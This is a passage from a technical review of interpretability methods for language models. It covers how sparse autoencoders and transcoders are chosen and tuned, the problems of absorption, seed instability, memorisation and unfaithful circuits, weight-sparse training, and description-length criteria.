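Too high an L0 also causes mixing, but in the 50-feature model many units were still correct at an L0 of 18, whereas every unit was affected at 5. Starting too high was also easier to recover from than starting too low. Lowering L0 from 20 to 11 during training produced the right features, but raising it from 2 to 11 left many of them wrong.

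To choose L0 without knowing the true features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compare the units' directions with each other. If *dᵢ* is the direction of unit *i*, they compute

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \text{average of } |\cos(d_i, d_j)| \text{ over all pairs of units}$$

Units that mix in the same features become more alike. If two units have perpendicular directions and each gains 0.3 parts of the same third feature, their cosine rises from 0 to about 0.08. In the models with known features, the average cosine between units was lowest at the true L0.

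Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained dictionaries of 32,768 units on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B over a range of L0 values. In both models, the average rose steeply once L0 fell below about 200. The dictionaries also did best at roughly that L0 on a benchmark of more than 100 tasks, in which a probe has to identify a property from a few units. Many public dictionaries have an L0 below 100, so they conclude that most dictionaries in use are too sparse.

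The method requires training many dictionaries, and it is better at ruling out a low L0 than at finding the best one. On one Gemma layer, the average barely changed over a wide range of L0. There may also be no single best value. At an L0 of 750, some of Gemma's units seemed to have become cleaner while others mixed more features. In *A is for Absorption*, the units for first letters were cleanest at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of the same model and 50 to 100 in the second half, well below 200. That paper used different dictionaries and these results cover only one type of concept, but an L0 that is best on average can be wrong for the concept someone cares about.

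### Different dictionaries from the same data

Absorption, hedging and wrong L0 values would mislead every researcher in much the same way, but dictionaries also differ because training starts from random weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK dictionaries of 32,768 units on one layer of Pythia-160M. The two training runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights, which are set by a number called the seed.

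They paired each unit in one dictionary with a unit in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity. They counted a pair as shared if the encoder and decoder directions both gave the same pairing with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the units were shared. For dictionaries of about 131,000 units on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Even with nine dictionaries trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the units in a typical one had no match in any of the others.

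Some of the unmatched units are readable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where it was active. Its counterpart in the other dictionary, with a cosine similarity of 0.10, responded to fragments inside longer words, often in other languages. Units that appeared in more of the dictionaries had better descriptions on average, but a researcher with only one dictionary could miss many readable units.

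Paulo and Belrose found that longer training increased the overlap between dictionaries, while adding units or allowing more of them to be active reduced it. Dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK dictionaries did, even at similar sparsity.

### Massive activations

Delisle and Tan (2026) explain some of this difference in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. In many language models, a few entries of the activation vector take enormous values at a few positions in the text. As a result, between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the models they studied lies along one direction. A TopK dictionary can rebuild this direction in many ways.

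For example, suppose the activation vector is (10, 0), where the first coordinate is the dominant direction. A unit along (1, 0) reconstructs it with strength 10. Two units along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with strength 8.33, also reconstruct it exactly, because their second components cancel. Both solutions are well within a limit of 64 active units, so they have the same loss under TopK, and the result depends on the random start. An L1 penalty favors the single unit, because its total strength is 10 rather than 16.7.

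Units like those in the pair can seem very important to the network, because researchers often rank units by how much removing them damages the network's predictions. Setting one of the pair to zero leaves a vector of (5, 6.67) or (5, −6.67), and the large second component, which wasn't in the original activations, damages the predictions. On GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 highest-ranked units had no match in a dictionary trained from another seed, compared with about 27 of 50 units chosen at random.

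Delisle and Tan tested the explanation by adding an L1 penalty to dictionaries that didn't already penalise the final strengths of their units. On GPT-2, the share of top-50 units with a match rose from 6.4% to 94.9% for TopK dictionaries, while sparsity and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%. For gated dictionaries, whose usual penalty applies only to the choice of active units, the share rose from 11% to 98%.

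This is strong evidence that the penalty can determine which of several equally good reconstructions training produces, but weaker evidence that the chosen units are features of the network, because runs with the same penalty can share a mistake. With the added penalty, the number of units partly aligned with the dominant direction rose from 65 to 1,307 in each TopK dictionary, and separate runs agreed on most of them.

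A more direct fix is to remove the dominant direction from the activations before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of matched top-50 units from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. It also reduced the reconstruction error outside the dominant direction by up to 33.9%. Delisle and Tan's dictionaries for Qwen-2.5-7B had explained 99.96% of the total variance, which made it easy to overlook that they missed 33% of the variance outside that direction. Across whole dictionaries, however, the share of matched units still ranged from 44% to 68%, so massive activations explain the instability of the top-ranked units much better than the rest of the instability.

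### Readable units from untrained networks

People usually judge a dictionary partly by whether its units are easy to describe. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this criterion by training dictionaries on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They scored each unit's description by whether a language model could use it to tell if the marked words in other texts activated the unit.

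On the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped at every layer tested. The scores were close to chance only in a control where each occurrence of a word had fresh random noise as its input vector. In smaller models, the trained network had a clearer advantage.

One likely explanation is that text is already sparse. Most words are rare, and a random network turns the same word into similar activations each time, so a dictionary can find a unit for it. "Active on the word *serendipitous*" accurately describes such a unit, even though the network has learned nothing about the word. Heap and colleagues found some support for this explanation when they measured how widely each unit's activity was spread over different words. Units in random networks tended to respond to one or a few words at every layer, while the spread in trained networks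 increased in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract concepts.

Dictionaries from trained networks may be better than those from random networks in a way that the usual scores don't measure. Earlier work on chess-playing models found a large difference between trained and random networks, perhaps because useful chess concepts don't correspond to rare inputs as neatly as concepts in text do. For language, a high score shows that a description fits a unit, but a comparison with a random network is needed to show that the unit reflects something learned.

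### Nested dictionaries

The best-known fix for absorption changes the structure of the dictionary. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains several nested dictionaries of increasing size. The smallest might consist of the first 128 units and the next of the first 512. Each has to reconstruct the input using only its own units, and the loss is the sum of their losses. Broad concepts help most with reconstruction when there are few units, so they tend to end up in the smallest dictionary, and more specific ones in the units that the larger dictionaries add.

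The example of *animal* and *dog* shows how this discourages absorption. Suppose the inner dictionary contains only the *animal* unit. If the unit is active for all animals, the inner dictionary misses only the *dog* feature on the 10% of inputs with dogs, so its average error is 0.1. If the unit stays off for dogs, the inner dictionary misses both features on those inputs, and its average error is 0.2. Absorption therefore adds 0.1 to the error. It also reduces the average number of active units per input by 0.1 in each dictionary, which lowers the total sparsity penalty by 0.2λ. The faithful version has the lower loss whenever λ is below 0.5.

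But inner dictionaries are narrow, which makes them prone to hedging. In the same example, a single unit that mixes about 0.4 parts of *dog* into every part of *animal* has an error of 0.06, compared with 0.1 for the faithful unit. *Feature Hedging* therefore describes the nested design as reducing absorption but increasing hedging.

Absorption subtracts some of the child from the parent unit's encoder, while hedging adds some. *Feature Hedging* tries to make the two errors cancel by giving the inner dictionaries less weight in the loss. In a model with one parent and three children, an inner weight of 0.25 gave almost perfect units. On Gemma-2-2B, the best results on several measures came from giving each dictionary about three-quarters of the weight of the next larger one. This version beat both the ordinary and the evenly weighted nested dictionary at identifying properties from a few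 units, and it still had little absorption. Heavier inner weights did better on a test of removing unwanted concepts, and the paper can't explain why. The right weight also depends on how often each child occurs with its parent, so a single setting can't correct every unit.

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that nested dictionaries are among the best on benchmarks for probing and for removing chosen concepts, and that their performance stays level or improves as they grow, while that of ordinary dictionaries often declines. It also notes that nesting doesn't ensure that separate training runs, or runs at different sparsity levels, find the same units.

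### Whether there is one right dictionary

Paulo and Belrose suggest more generally, based on the differences between seeds, that a dictionary is one useful way of dividing up the activation space rather than a list of the features the network really uses. Concepts can also be divided further in more than one way. *A is for Absorption* describes an experiment in which other researchers trained a second dictionary on the directions of the first and split a unit for "Einstein" into parts that included "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". The original unit and its parts may both be correct descriptions.

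There is some evidence that different dictionaries describe the same thing. Delisle and Tan cite a 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that individual units often fail to recur across seeds, but the spaces that groups of units span largely do. But a recurring space is less informative than a recurring unit, because the two rival dictionaries for *rain* and *music* also span the same plane.

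The view works well for feature splitting, where one unit for the letter L supports the same conclusions about the network as separate units for uppercase and lowercase L. It works less well for absorption. If a researcher deletes the *animal* unit from the faithful dictionary, the network no longer represents *animal* on any input, but deleting the unit with the same label from the absorbed dictionary leaves the concept in place whenever the text is about a dog.

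## Sparse replacements for a network's computation

A dictionary describes what a layer's activations contain, but not how the network computed them. To follow the computation, researchers often train a sparse replacement for part of the network and trace the steps inside it. As with dictionaries, the sparsity penalty influences which of many possible replacements training selects. Unlike a dictionary, however, a replacement can go wrong by reaching the right output through steps the network never takes.

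### Transcoders

Most language models are transformers, in which attention heads alternate with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), small networks that process each position in the text separately. A feature in an MLP's output typically depends on many neurons, each with its own non-linear function, so it is hard to say in general which input features produce it. Suppose a researcher finds that, on one text, a feature for Polish surnames activates an output feature. English surnames might activate the same output feature, and Polish surnames might not activate it on other texts, so the researcher has to work out the connection again for every text.

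Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give this example and avoid the problem by replacing the MLP with a transcoder. This is a much wider MLP with few active units on any input. It is built like a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to produce the MLP's output instead of reconstructing its own input. If *x* is the input, *ŷ* the transcoder's output and *z* the list of its units' strengths, training minimises

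$$\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x)-\hat y\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

Each unit has an encoder direction *e*, which determines what it responds to, and a decoder direction *d*, which it adds to the output. At a single position in the text, an earlier unit *i* with strength *zᵢ* contributes *zᵢ*(*dᵢ* · *eⱼ*) directly to the input of a later unit *j*. The dot product *dᵢ* · *eⱼ* is the same for every text. If it is 0.5, unit *i* contributes 1.5 when its strength is 3 and nothing when it is off.

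Transcoders reconstructed the MLP's output at least as well as sparse autoencoders at the same sparsity, on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, but Dunefsky and colleagues tuned the learning rate only for transcoders. In a blind comparison of 50 random units of each kind, they found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder units and 38 autoencoder units. They also used the connections to work out what a unit does before reading any text that activates it. For one unit in GPT-2, the connections led back to semicolons, surnames, years and an opening bracket. They guessed that the unit responds to semicolons between citations, then confirmed this by reading the texts.

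### A unit that memorises one input

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, writes that he and others underappreciated how much changed when the field moved from modelling representations to modelling computation. He thinks readable features that explain a layer's activations may be awkward for studying its computation but won't mislead anyone about what the activations contain. Absorption suggests that this is too optimistic. Still, interpreting a layer with a transcoder requires a stronger claim, that the transcoder computes its output as the layer does. Two sorting programs can return the same list by different algorithms, and two layers can agree on the training data but differ on other inputs.

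Replacing one layer at a time limits how much the replacement's computation can differ from the original network's. Similarly, two sorting programs that must hold the same values in memory after every step are probably running the same algorithm. Olah's toy model shows that the replacement can still be wrong within a single layer.

The layer in his model takes the absolute value of each entry of its input, which requires two units per entry:

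$$y_i=|x_i|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

Each entry of an ordinary input is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on such inputs learned the layer's units almost exactly. Olah then made a single input, *p* = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed a unit that activates on *p* and outputs the whole of *p*, and the units for the first three entries stopped activating on *p*. The layer processes *p* like any other input, so the transcoder had memorised something that the layer hadn't.

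A simplified version shows what the transcoder gains. The memorising unit computes ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ − 2) and writes 1 to each of the first three outputs. The unit for a positive first entry computes ReLU(*x*₁ − ½*x*₂ − ½*x*₃) instead of ReLU(*x*₁), and the units for the second and third entries change in the same way. The table covers three inputs without negative entries.

| First three entries | Layer's output | Faithful transcoder: output | Active units | Memorising transcoder: output | Active units |
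|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 (*p*) | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 2 |

On *p*, the memorising transcoder lowers a penalty on the number of active units from 3λ to λ, and a penalty on total strength from 3λ to about 1.73λ if each decoder direction has length 1. But it is wrong on inputs such as (1, 1, 0), and on some with negative entries. If *p* makes up a share *r* of the data, memorising reduces the average counting penalty by 2λ*r*, so it lowers the total loss when the errors on other inputs add less than that. This fits Olah's finding that the amount of memorisation depended on the product of the repetition rate and the strength of the penalty.

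Real networks memorise some texts, and a faithful transcoder needs a unit for each of them. A researcher who finds such a unit can't tell from its output on the text whether the network memorised it or only the transcoder did.

### Matching how the output changes

The two transcoders give the same output on *p*, but they respond differently to small changes in it. The Jacobian of a layer is the matrix whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the rate at which output *i* changes with input *j*. For the first three entries at *p*, the Jacobians are

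$$J_{\text{layer}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad J_{\text{memorising}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Each of the layer's outputs depends only on its own input, but in the memorising transcoder, raising any of the three inputs raises all three outputs. Olah's remedy, Jacobian matching, adds to the loss the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the layer's Jacobian and the transcoder's. This sum is 6 for the memorising transcoder and 0 for the faithful one. Computing whole Jacobians would take a lot of compute in a large model, so in practice one multiplies both by random vectors and takes the squared difference between the results, which is proportional on average to the full sum.

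Jacobian matching removed the memorising unit in the toy model, although the units for the first three entries remained slightly inaccurate. It is a stricter measure of fit rather than a preference for sparsity, because it also checks the transcoder against the layer on inputs close to the training data.

A transcoder could pass this check while keeping the memorising unit. Suppose we add three units that compute ReLU(*xⱼ* − 0.99), one for each of the first three entries, and have each subtract its strength from the other two outputs. At *p*, each new unit has a strength of only 0.01, so the outputs fall by 0.02. But each unit's slope is 1, so together they cancel all six off-diagonal entries and the Jacobian matches exactly. With decoder lengths included, they add about 0.04 to the total strength, bringing it to about 1.77, still well below the faithful transcoder's 3.

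Olah describes this trick, in which units with large gradients are barely active, and compares it to gradient masking, a known problem in research on adversarial attacks. The trick works because a barely active unit adds little to the total strength, though it still counts as an active unit. A penalty on the number of active units would not reward the trick, since the version that uses it has four active units on *p*, one more than the faithful transcoder. Olah penalised the hyperbolic tangent of the strengths, which is closer to a count because it levels off near 1, and he reports that this helps significantly. He also suggests penalising each unit's contribution to the Jacobian.

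In a real network, an exact match may not be desirable. If a feature is spread over ten neurons that also represent other things, activating it produces one strong effect and nine weak ones. A transcoder shouldn't have to copy the weak effects, which are by-products of superposition. Olah presents all these results as preliminary, like a colleague's first experiments shared at a lab meeting.

### Sparse connections between two dictionaries

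In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) keep the MLP and train one TopK dictionary on its input and another on its output. They add to the loss the absolute values of the entries in the Jacobian, which are the slopes of each output unit's strength with respect to each input unit's. This penalty favours pairs of dictionaries in which each output unit depends on only a few input units.

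With 32,000 units in each dictionary, the full Jacobian would have about a billion entries for every word. But if only 32 units are active in each dictionary, at most 32 × 32 = 1,024 entries can be nonzero, and Farnik and colleagues derived a formula for computing these quickly. Training a pair of dictionaries takes about twice as long as training a single ordinary one.

On Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters, the penalty made the connections much sparser. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, and the units stayed about as readable. The connections also became much sparser in trained models than in copies with randomised weights. This comparison is useful because Heap and colleagues had found that readability scores hardly distinguish between dictionaries from trained networks and dictionaries from random ones. The result suggests that training gives a network sparse connections,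 which the penalty then brings out. It does not suggest that the units the penalty selects are the network's own features.

The original MLP still runs between the dictionaries, so a different mechanism can't replace it. A transcoder lacks this protection, but its connections are the same on every input.

### Units that write to many layers

A separate transcoder for each layer often finds a similar unit in several layers in a row, each activating the next. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, combine them with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its units reads the activations at one layer and can write to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one. If *a*^ℓ′ lists the strengths of the units that read at layer ℓ′, the reconstruction of the MLP output at layer ℓ is

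$$\hat y^{\,\ell}=\sum_{\ell'\le \ell}W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

Ameisen and colleagues trained such transcoders at Anthropic on an 18-layer model, with up to 10 million units, and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with up to 30 million. When they replaced all the MLPs of the 18-layer model, the resulting model predicted the same next word as the original in about half of the test cases, which included only words that the original predicted correctly and with at most 80% confidence. To study a single prompt, they therefore add the remaining errors back and keep the original attention patterns, so that the outputs match exactly. They then draw a graph of which units influence which others.

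Graphs from a cross-layer transcoder are easier to read than those from separate transcoders. In one comparison, the average path from input to output was 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate ones. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders showed a seven-step path through Copenhagen units, which the cross-layer transcoder collapsed into units at layer 1. The separate transcoders also showed Copenhagen units activating a Denmark unit, followed by a chain in which city and country units reinforced each other. The cross-layer graph omitted this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues note that if the model works this way, the cross-layer transcoder is unfaithful to it.

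They tested their graphs by changing units and observing the original model. One unit's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first unit from the model. When they made the same change in both the replacement and the original, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. So the graphs are a reasonable source of hypotheses, but less reliable over long chains of steps.

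### Two steps turned into one

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) examines a network whose steps are known because the researchers set its weights by hand. It computes (*a* XOR *b*) AND (*c* XOR *d*), where each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. The first layer has four neurons:

$$e=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad f=\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad g=\mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad h=\mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

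If *a* and *b* differ, either *e* or *f* is 1, and otherwise both are 0. The same holds for *c*, *d*, *g* and *h*. The second layer has a single neuron that combines the results:

$$i=\mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

This is 1 only when both pairs differ. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the activations, so there is no superposition.

The researchers trained cross-layer transcoders with 32 units per layer on all 16 inputs. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, the transcoder reconstructed both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer units. Eight first-layer units formed a lookup table. Four each detected one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and wrote both the intermediate results and the final answer. The other four detected cases where a pair is equal. Separate transcoders for each layer also reconstructed both layers perfectly, but their second-layer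 units read *e*, *f*, *g* and *h*, as the network's own neuron does.

The two explanations predict different effects from cutting the connection between the layers. The cut breaks the original network because the second layer no longer receives the results it needs. Under the lookup table explanation, the second layer doesn't use those results, so the cut shouldn't matter.

The sparsity penalty favours the lookup table because it barely penalises a unit for writing to additional layers. For each active unit, Ameisen and colleagues' penalty is

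$$\lambda\tanh\big(c\,\lVert W_{\text{dec}}\rVert\,a\big)$$

where *a* is the unit's strength, *c* is a constant, and the length in the middle is that of all its decoder vectors joined into one. Writing equally long vectors to two layers increases this length by a factor of √2, not 2. Suppose the expression in brackets is 2 for a unit that writes to one layer. Its penalty is 0.96λ. Writing to a second layer raises the expression to 2.83 and the penalty to 0.99λ, an increase of 0.03λ. Using a separate unit at the second layer would add another 0.96λ. In a TopK version, which limits only the number of active units, additional decoders are completely free.

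The size of the lookup table does not prevent this. Computing something in one step usually takes many more units than computing it in several, but the penalty applies only to active units, and a table needs few of those at a time however many entries it has. The table in this example is also very small, since there are only 16 possible inputs. For a computation with many inputs, the table might be impractically large, which would force the transcoder to use intermediate steps.

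### Signs of the same bias in language models

The study has only indirect evidence for language models. If cross-layer transcoders move computation into early layers, unusually many of their early units should be active. On GPT-2, the first layer often had more than three times as many active units as later ones. Separate transcoders for each layer, trained jointly under the same conditions, had similar numbers of active units at every layer, so GPT-2's activations alone don't explain the imbalance.

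On the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the researchers compared graphs from publicly available transcoders. Each layer contributed about equally to the predicted word with separate transcoders, but nearly all of the contribution came from the first two layers with the cross-layer transcoder. The public account lists 60 prompts in the text but 45 under the figure, and the paper's abstract gives no number. Different groups had trained the two sets of transcoders, so this comparison is less controlled than the one on GPT-2.

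The choice of transcoder can change the explanation of a behaviour. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", a phrase in the widely used MIT software licence, Gemma predicts "sell". The separate transcoders have units that promote forms of "sell" and others that respond to lists of present-tense verbs. The verb-list units activated on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 controls. Changing their strength made the model predict "selling" instead, and had a similar effect on an invented licence. These results suggest that the model uses general grammar, with a little memorisation. The cross-layer transcoder had no counterpart to the verb-list units, and its graph suggested that the model had memorised the text.

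The steering experiment is good evidence that the model represents something about verb forms, but not that it normally reaches "sell" this way. The researchers acknowledge that the cross-layer transcoder could be correct here and that the intermediate step found with the separate transcoders could be an artifact.

One suggestion is to add up the lengths of a unit's decoder vectors instead of joining the vectors and taking the length of the result, so that writing to *N* layers would count about *N* times as much as writing to one. A commenter who had tried this on Qwen 3 models saw little difference in how activity was spread across layers. One possible reason is that the hyperbolic tangent in the penalty has already levelled off. In the example above, the change would raise the penalty for writing to two layers only slightly, from 0.99λ to just under λ. Another suggestion is to let each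 unit write only to the next few layers, which would prevent the longest shortcuts but also rule out some features that do persist across more layers.

### Whether correct predictions are enough

Another commenter asked the researchers to test the XOR transcoders on inputs other than 1 and −1. This commenter took faithfulness to be about predicting behaviour on new kinds of input, and thought an unfaithful circuit mattered only if it led to wrong predictions there. One of the researchers replied that two circuits can agree on every input and still work differently. For example, a network might multiply *x* by *y* by adding up *y* copies of *x*, or by the method children learn at school. Both methods always give the right product, but it would be false to explain the network's computation by the method it doesn't use.

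The commenter's standard is close to the pragmatic view of interpretations and is easier to test. But the two methods of multiplication have different intermediate values, so changing one of these values has different effects even though the two methods give the same output for every input.

### Making the network itself sparse

A transcoder approximates a network that was trained without regard for sparsity. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead make the network itself sparse during training. After each training step, they keep only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually lower the number kept until, in their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remains. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which discourages the network from spreading a concept over many neurons.

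They trained small models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. To find the circuit for a task, they learn a mask that keeps or removes each node, where a node is a neuron or a single channel through which a component reads or writes. Removed nodes stay fixed at their average activation. The search minimises

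$$\text{error on the task}+\lambda\times\text{number of nodes kept}$$

At the same accuracy, circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. The sparse model's circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double marks. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

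Gao and colleagues found that each circuit could perform its task with the rest of the model fixed at its average values, and that removing the circuit from the full model severely damaged performance. They also used one circuit to predict mistakes. A model that had to decide how many brackets close a list seemed to measure nesting depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over the whole text. If so, a long enough list should dilute the signal and cause the model to treat a nested list as flat. The full model made this mistake on long lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This result is stronger evidence for the interpretation than the circuit's size, because the prediction concerned inputs that weren't used to find the circuit.

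Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of the same ability, so Gao and colleagues don't expect anyone to build a frontier model this way. In preliminary experiments, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used the maps to make the corresponding change in the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to output the other type.

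They also acknowledge that their circuits fail a stricter test called causal scrubbing. To pass, the network must behave the same when an activation is swapped for another with the same meaning in the explanation, and when an irrelevant node's activation is replaced with its value on a random input. Fixing a node at its average is a weaker test because it removes variation that might have disrupted the circuit.

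### Pruned circuits that the network doesn't use

In 2026, a researcher repeated the experiments on models trained on simple stories and found that pruning can return small, readable circuits that don't match what the model does. Sparse models again mostly had smaller circuits than an ordinary one, though on one of the three tasks only two sparse models did. The researcher set removed nodes to zero rather than to their average values because this usually gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that averages might have given more faithful ones.

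One experiment applied pruning to a task that the model had never learned. A sentence such as "when Rita went home," normally continues with "she", but the new task required "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. Pruning produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task of predicting the pronoun. Pruning only removes parts of the model, so the behaviour came from the selection of parts to remove.

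Pruned circuits for real tasks also behaved differently from the full model. In the full model, one attention head attended from the end of the sentence to the name. In the pruned circuit, it attended equally to every word, which still worked because its remaining nodes responded almost only to names. Some nodes also changed meaning. One node distinguished questions from statements in a pruned circuit, but its activation at the end of a sentence in the full model didn't predict whether the sentence was a question.

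The clearest test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him", referring to Leo. In the pruning data, the two people always had different genders, so a circuit could do equally well by using the gender of the first name or the opposite of the second. Only the first rule works when both people have the same gender. The full model was right on 89% of sentences with different genders. When the genders were the same, it gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.81, so it couldn't have been relying on the second rule alone. Of 100 pruning runs with different random starts, 77 reached the target error, but many of the resulting circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero when the genders were the same.

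As with the SmartVault's two reporters, the data used for fitting didn't distinguish the rules, and the size penalty often favoured the wrong one. But here the researcher could compare each circuit with the full model on new sentences, so the mistake was easy to detect.

Part of the cause may be a step that rescales activations inside the model. Pruning makes the activations smaller, and the rescaling then magnifies whatever remains, so a few nodes can have a much larger effect than they had originally. Keeping the original scale produced larger circuits, which performed better on same-gender sentences in one model but worse in a smaller one. A commenter who works on parameter decomposition, which splits up a network's weights instead of its activations, suggested another cause, that a search with enough nodes to choose from can remove important ones whose effects cancel out. The commenter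 proposed removing random or deliberately difficult subsets of the supposedly irrelevant nodes, so that a circuit couldn't depend on one particular combination being absent.

These results count against the pruning method more than against sparse training. They don't undermine the bracket prediction, because Gao and colleagues confirmed it on the full model. But the sixteenfold difference in size was measured on pruned circuits, and nobody has yet tested how much of it remains when pruning must also preserve the model's own steps.

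## Description length as the measure of simplicity

The number of active units doesn't reflect the size of the dictionary, so penalising that number favours ever larger dictionaries, up to an infinitely wide one with a unit for every direction. Counting bits corrects this, because specifying which unit is active takes more bits when the dictionary is larger.

### Naming the active units

A description of an input has to state which units are active and how strongly. If *k* of a dictionary's *D* units are active and each strength takes *b* bits, the length is

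$$\log_2\binom{D}{k} + k\,b$$

The binomial coefficient is the number of ways to choose *k* units from *D*, and its base-2 logarithm is the number of bits needed to specify one choice.

| Active units | Bits to name them | Total at 2 bits per strength | Total at 8 bits per strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 1,000 | 138 | 178 | 298 |
| 10 of 1,000,000 | 178 | 198 | 258 |

A penalty on the number of active units favours the larger dictionary. The bit count favours the smaller one at 2 bits per strength and the larger one at 8, and the two are equal at about 4. The dictionaries and the network don't change, so the result depends on the chosen precision.

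The result also depends on how the code names units. A simpler code names them one at a time, using log₂ *D* bits for each. This takes about 199 bits for either dictionary, so the larger one gives the shorter description at any precision. The simpler code also records the order in which it lists the units, which is unnecessary and takes about 61 bits for twenty units but only 22 for ten.

### Choosing a dictionary by its description length

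Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat a dictionary as a way of sending activations to a friend. The sender transmits the strengths *z* for each input and, once, the decoder that turns strengths back into activations. The description length is the sum of the two:

$$DL = |z|_{\text{bits}} + |\mathrm{Dec}|_{\text{bits}}$$

They set a limit on the reconstruction error and choose the dictionary with the shortest description among those within the limit. They argue that the decoder's share of the description becomes negligible with enough inputs. If each direction has 768 entries of 8 bits, the larger dictionary in the table needs about 6 billion more bits for its decoder. It uses about 40 fewer bits per input at the higher precision, so its total description becomes shorter than the smaller dictionary's after roughly 150 million inputs.

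Short descriptions can still be unreadable, as any compressed file is. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a requirement called independent additivity. If *e*(*z*) is the explanation of a set of active units, it should roughly equal the sum of the explanations of the individual units:

$$e(z) \approx \sum_i e(z_i)$$

Each unit must be understandable on its own. Otherwise, a reader would have to learn what each combination of units means, and there are far too many combinations. This requirement also allows each unit to have its own code. The average code length for a unit is then the entropy of its strength, which is low for a unit that is nearly always off.

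For a public GPT-2 dictionary with 25,000 units, about 65 of them active, Ayonrinde and colleagues estimate a description length of 1,405 bits per token (a word or word fragment). Sending the 768 activations directly would take 5,376 bits. They also consider a dictionary with a separate unit for every possible text of 128 tokens, and report 13,993 bits. Their formula gives about 2,006, because it adds the 7 bits for the unit's strength to the bits needed to name the unit, whereas the reported figure seems to multiply them. With this correction, the 25,000-unit dictionary still gives the shortest description, but by a much smaller margin, and it is the only one of the three options that loses information.

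In their main experiment, they trained dictionaries of different widths on images of handwritten digits and compared those with the same reconstruction error. Narrow dictionaries with many active units learned small fragments of digits, while wide ones with few active units learned shapes close to whole digits. A dictionary of intermediate width gave the shortest description, and its units looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. This result is appealing, but it concerns the images and doesn't show whether a network that recognizes digits represents strokes.

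### Splitting, absorption and ties

Description length can also limit feature splitting. Suppose two features are each active on 20% of inputs. A dictionary can have one unit for each feature, or three units that are never active together: one for the first feature alone, one for the second alone, and one for both. The table gives averages per input and counts only the bits that record whether each unit is on.

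| Inputs with both features | Active units: two-unit dictionary | Active units: three-unit dictionary | Bits: two-unit dictionary | Bits: three-unit dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (independent) | 0.40 | 0.36 | 1.44 | 1.51 |
| 15% (correlated) | 0.40 | 0.25 | 1.44 | 1.18 |

The three-unit dictionary always has fewer active units. Its description is longer when the features are independent and shorter when they are strongly correlated. In the correlated case, the bit count favours the three-unit dictionary even if the network represents the two features separately.

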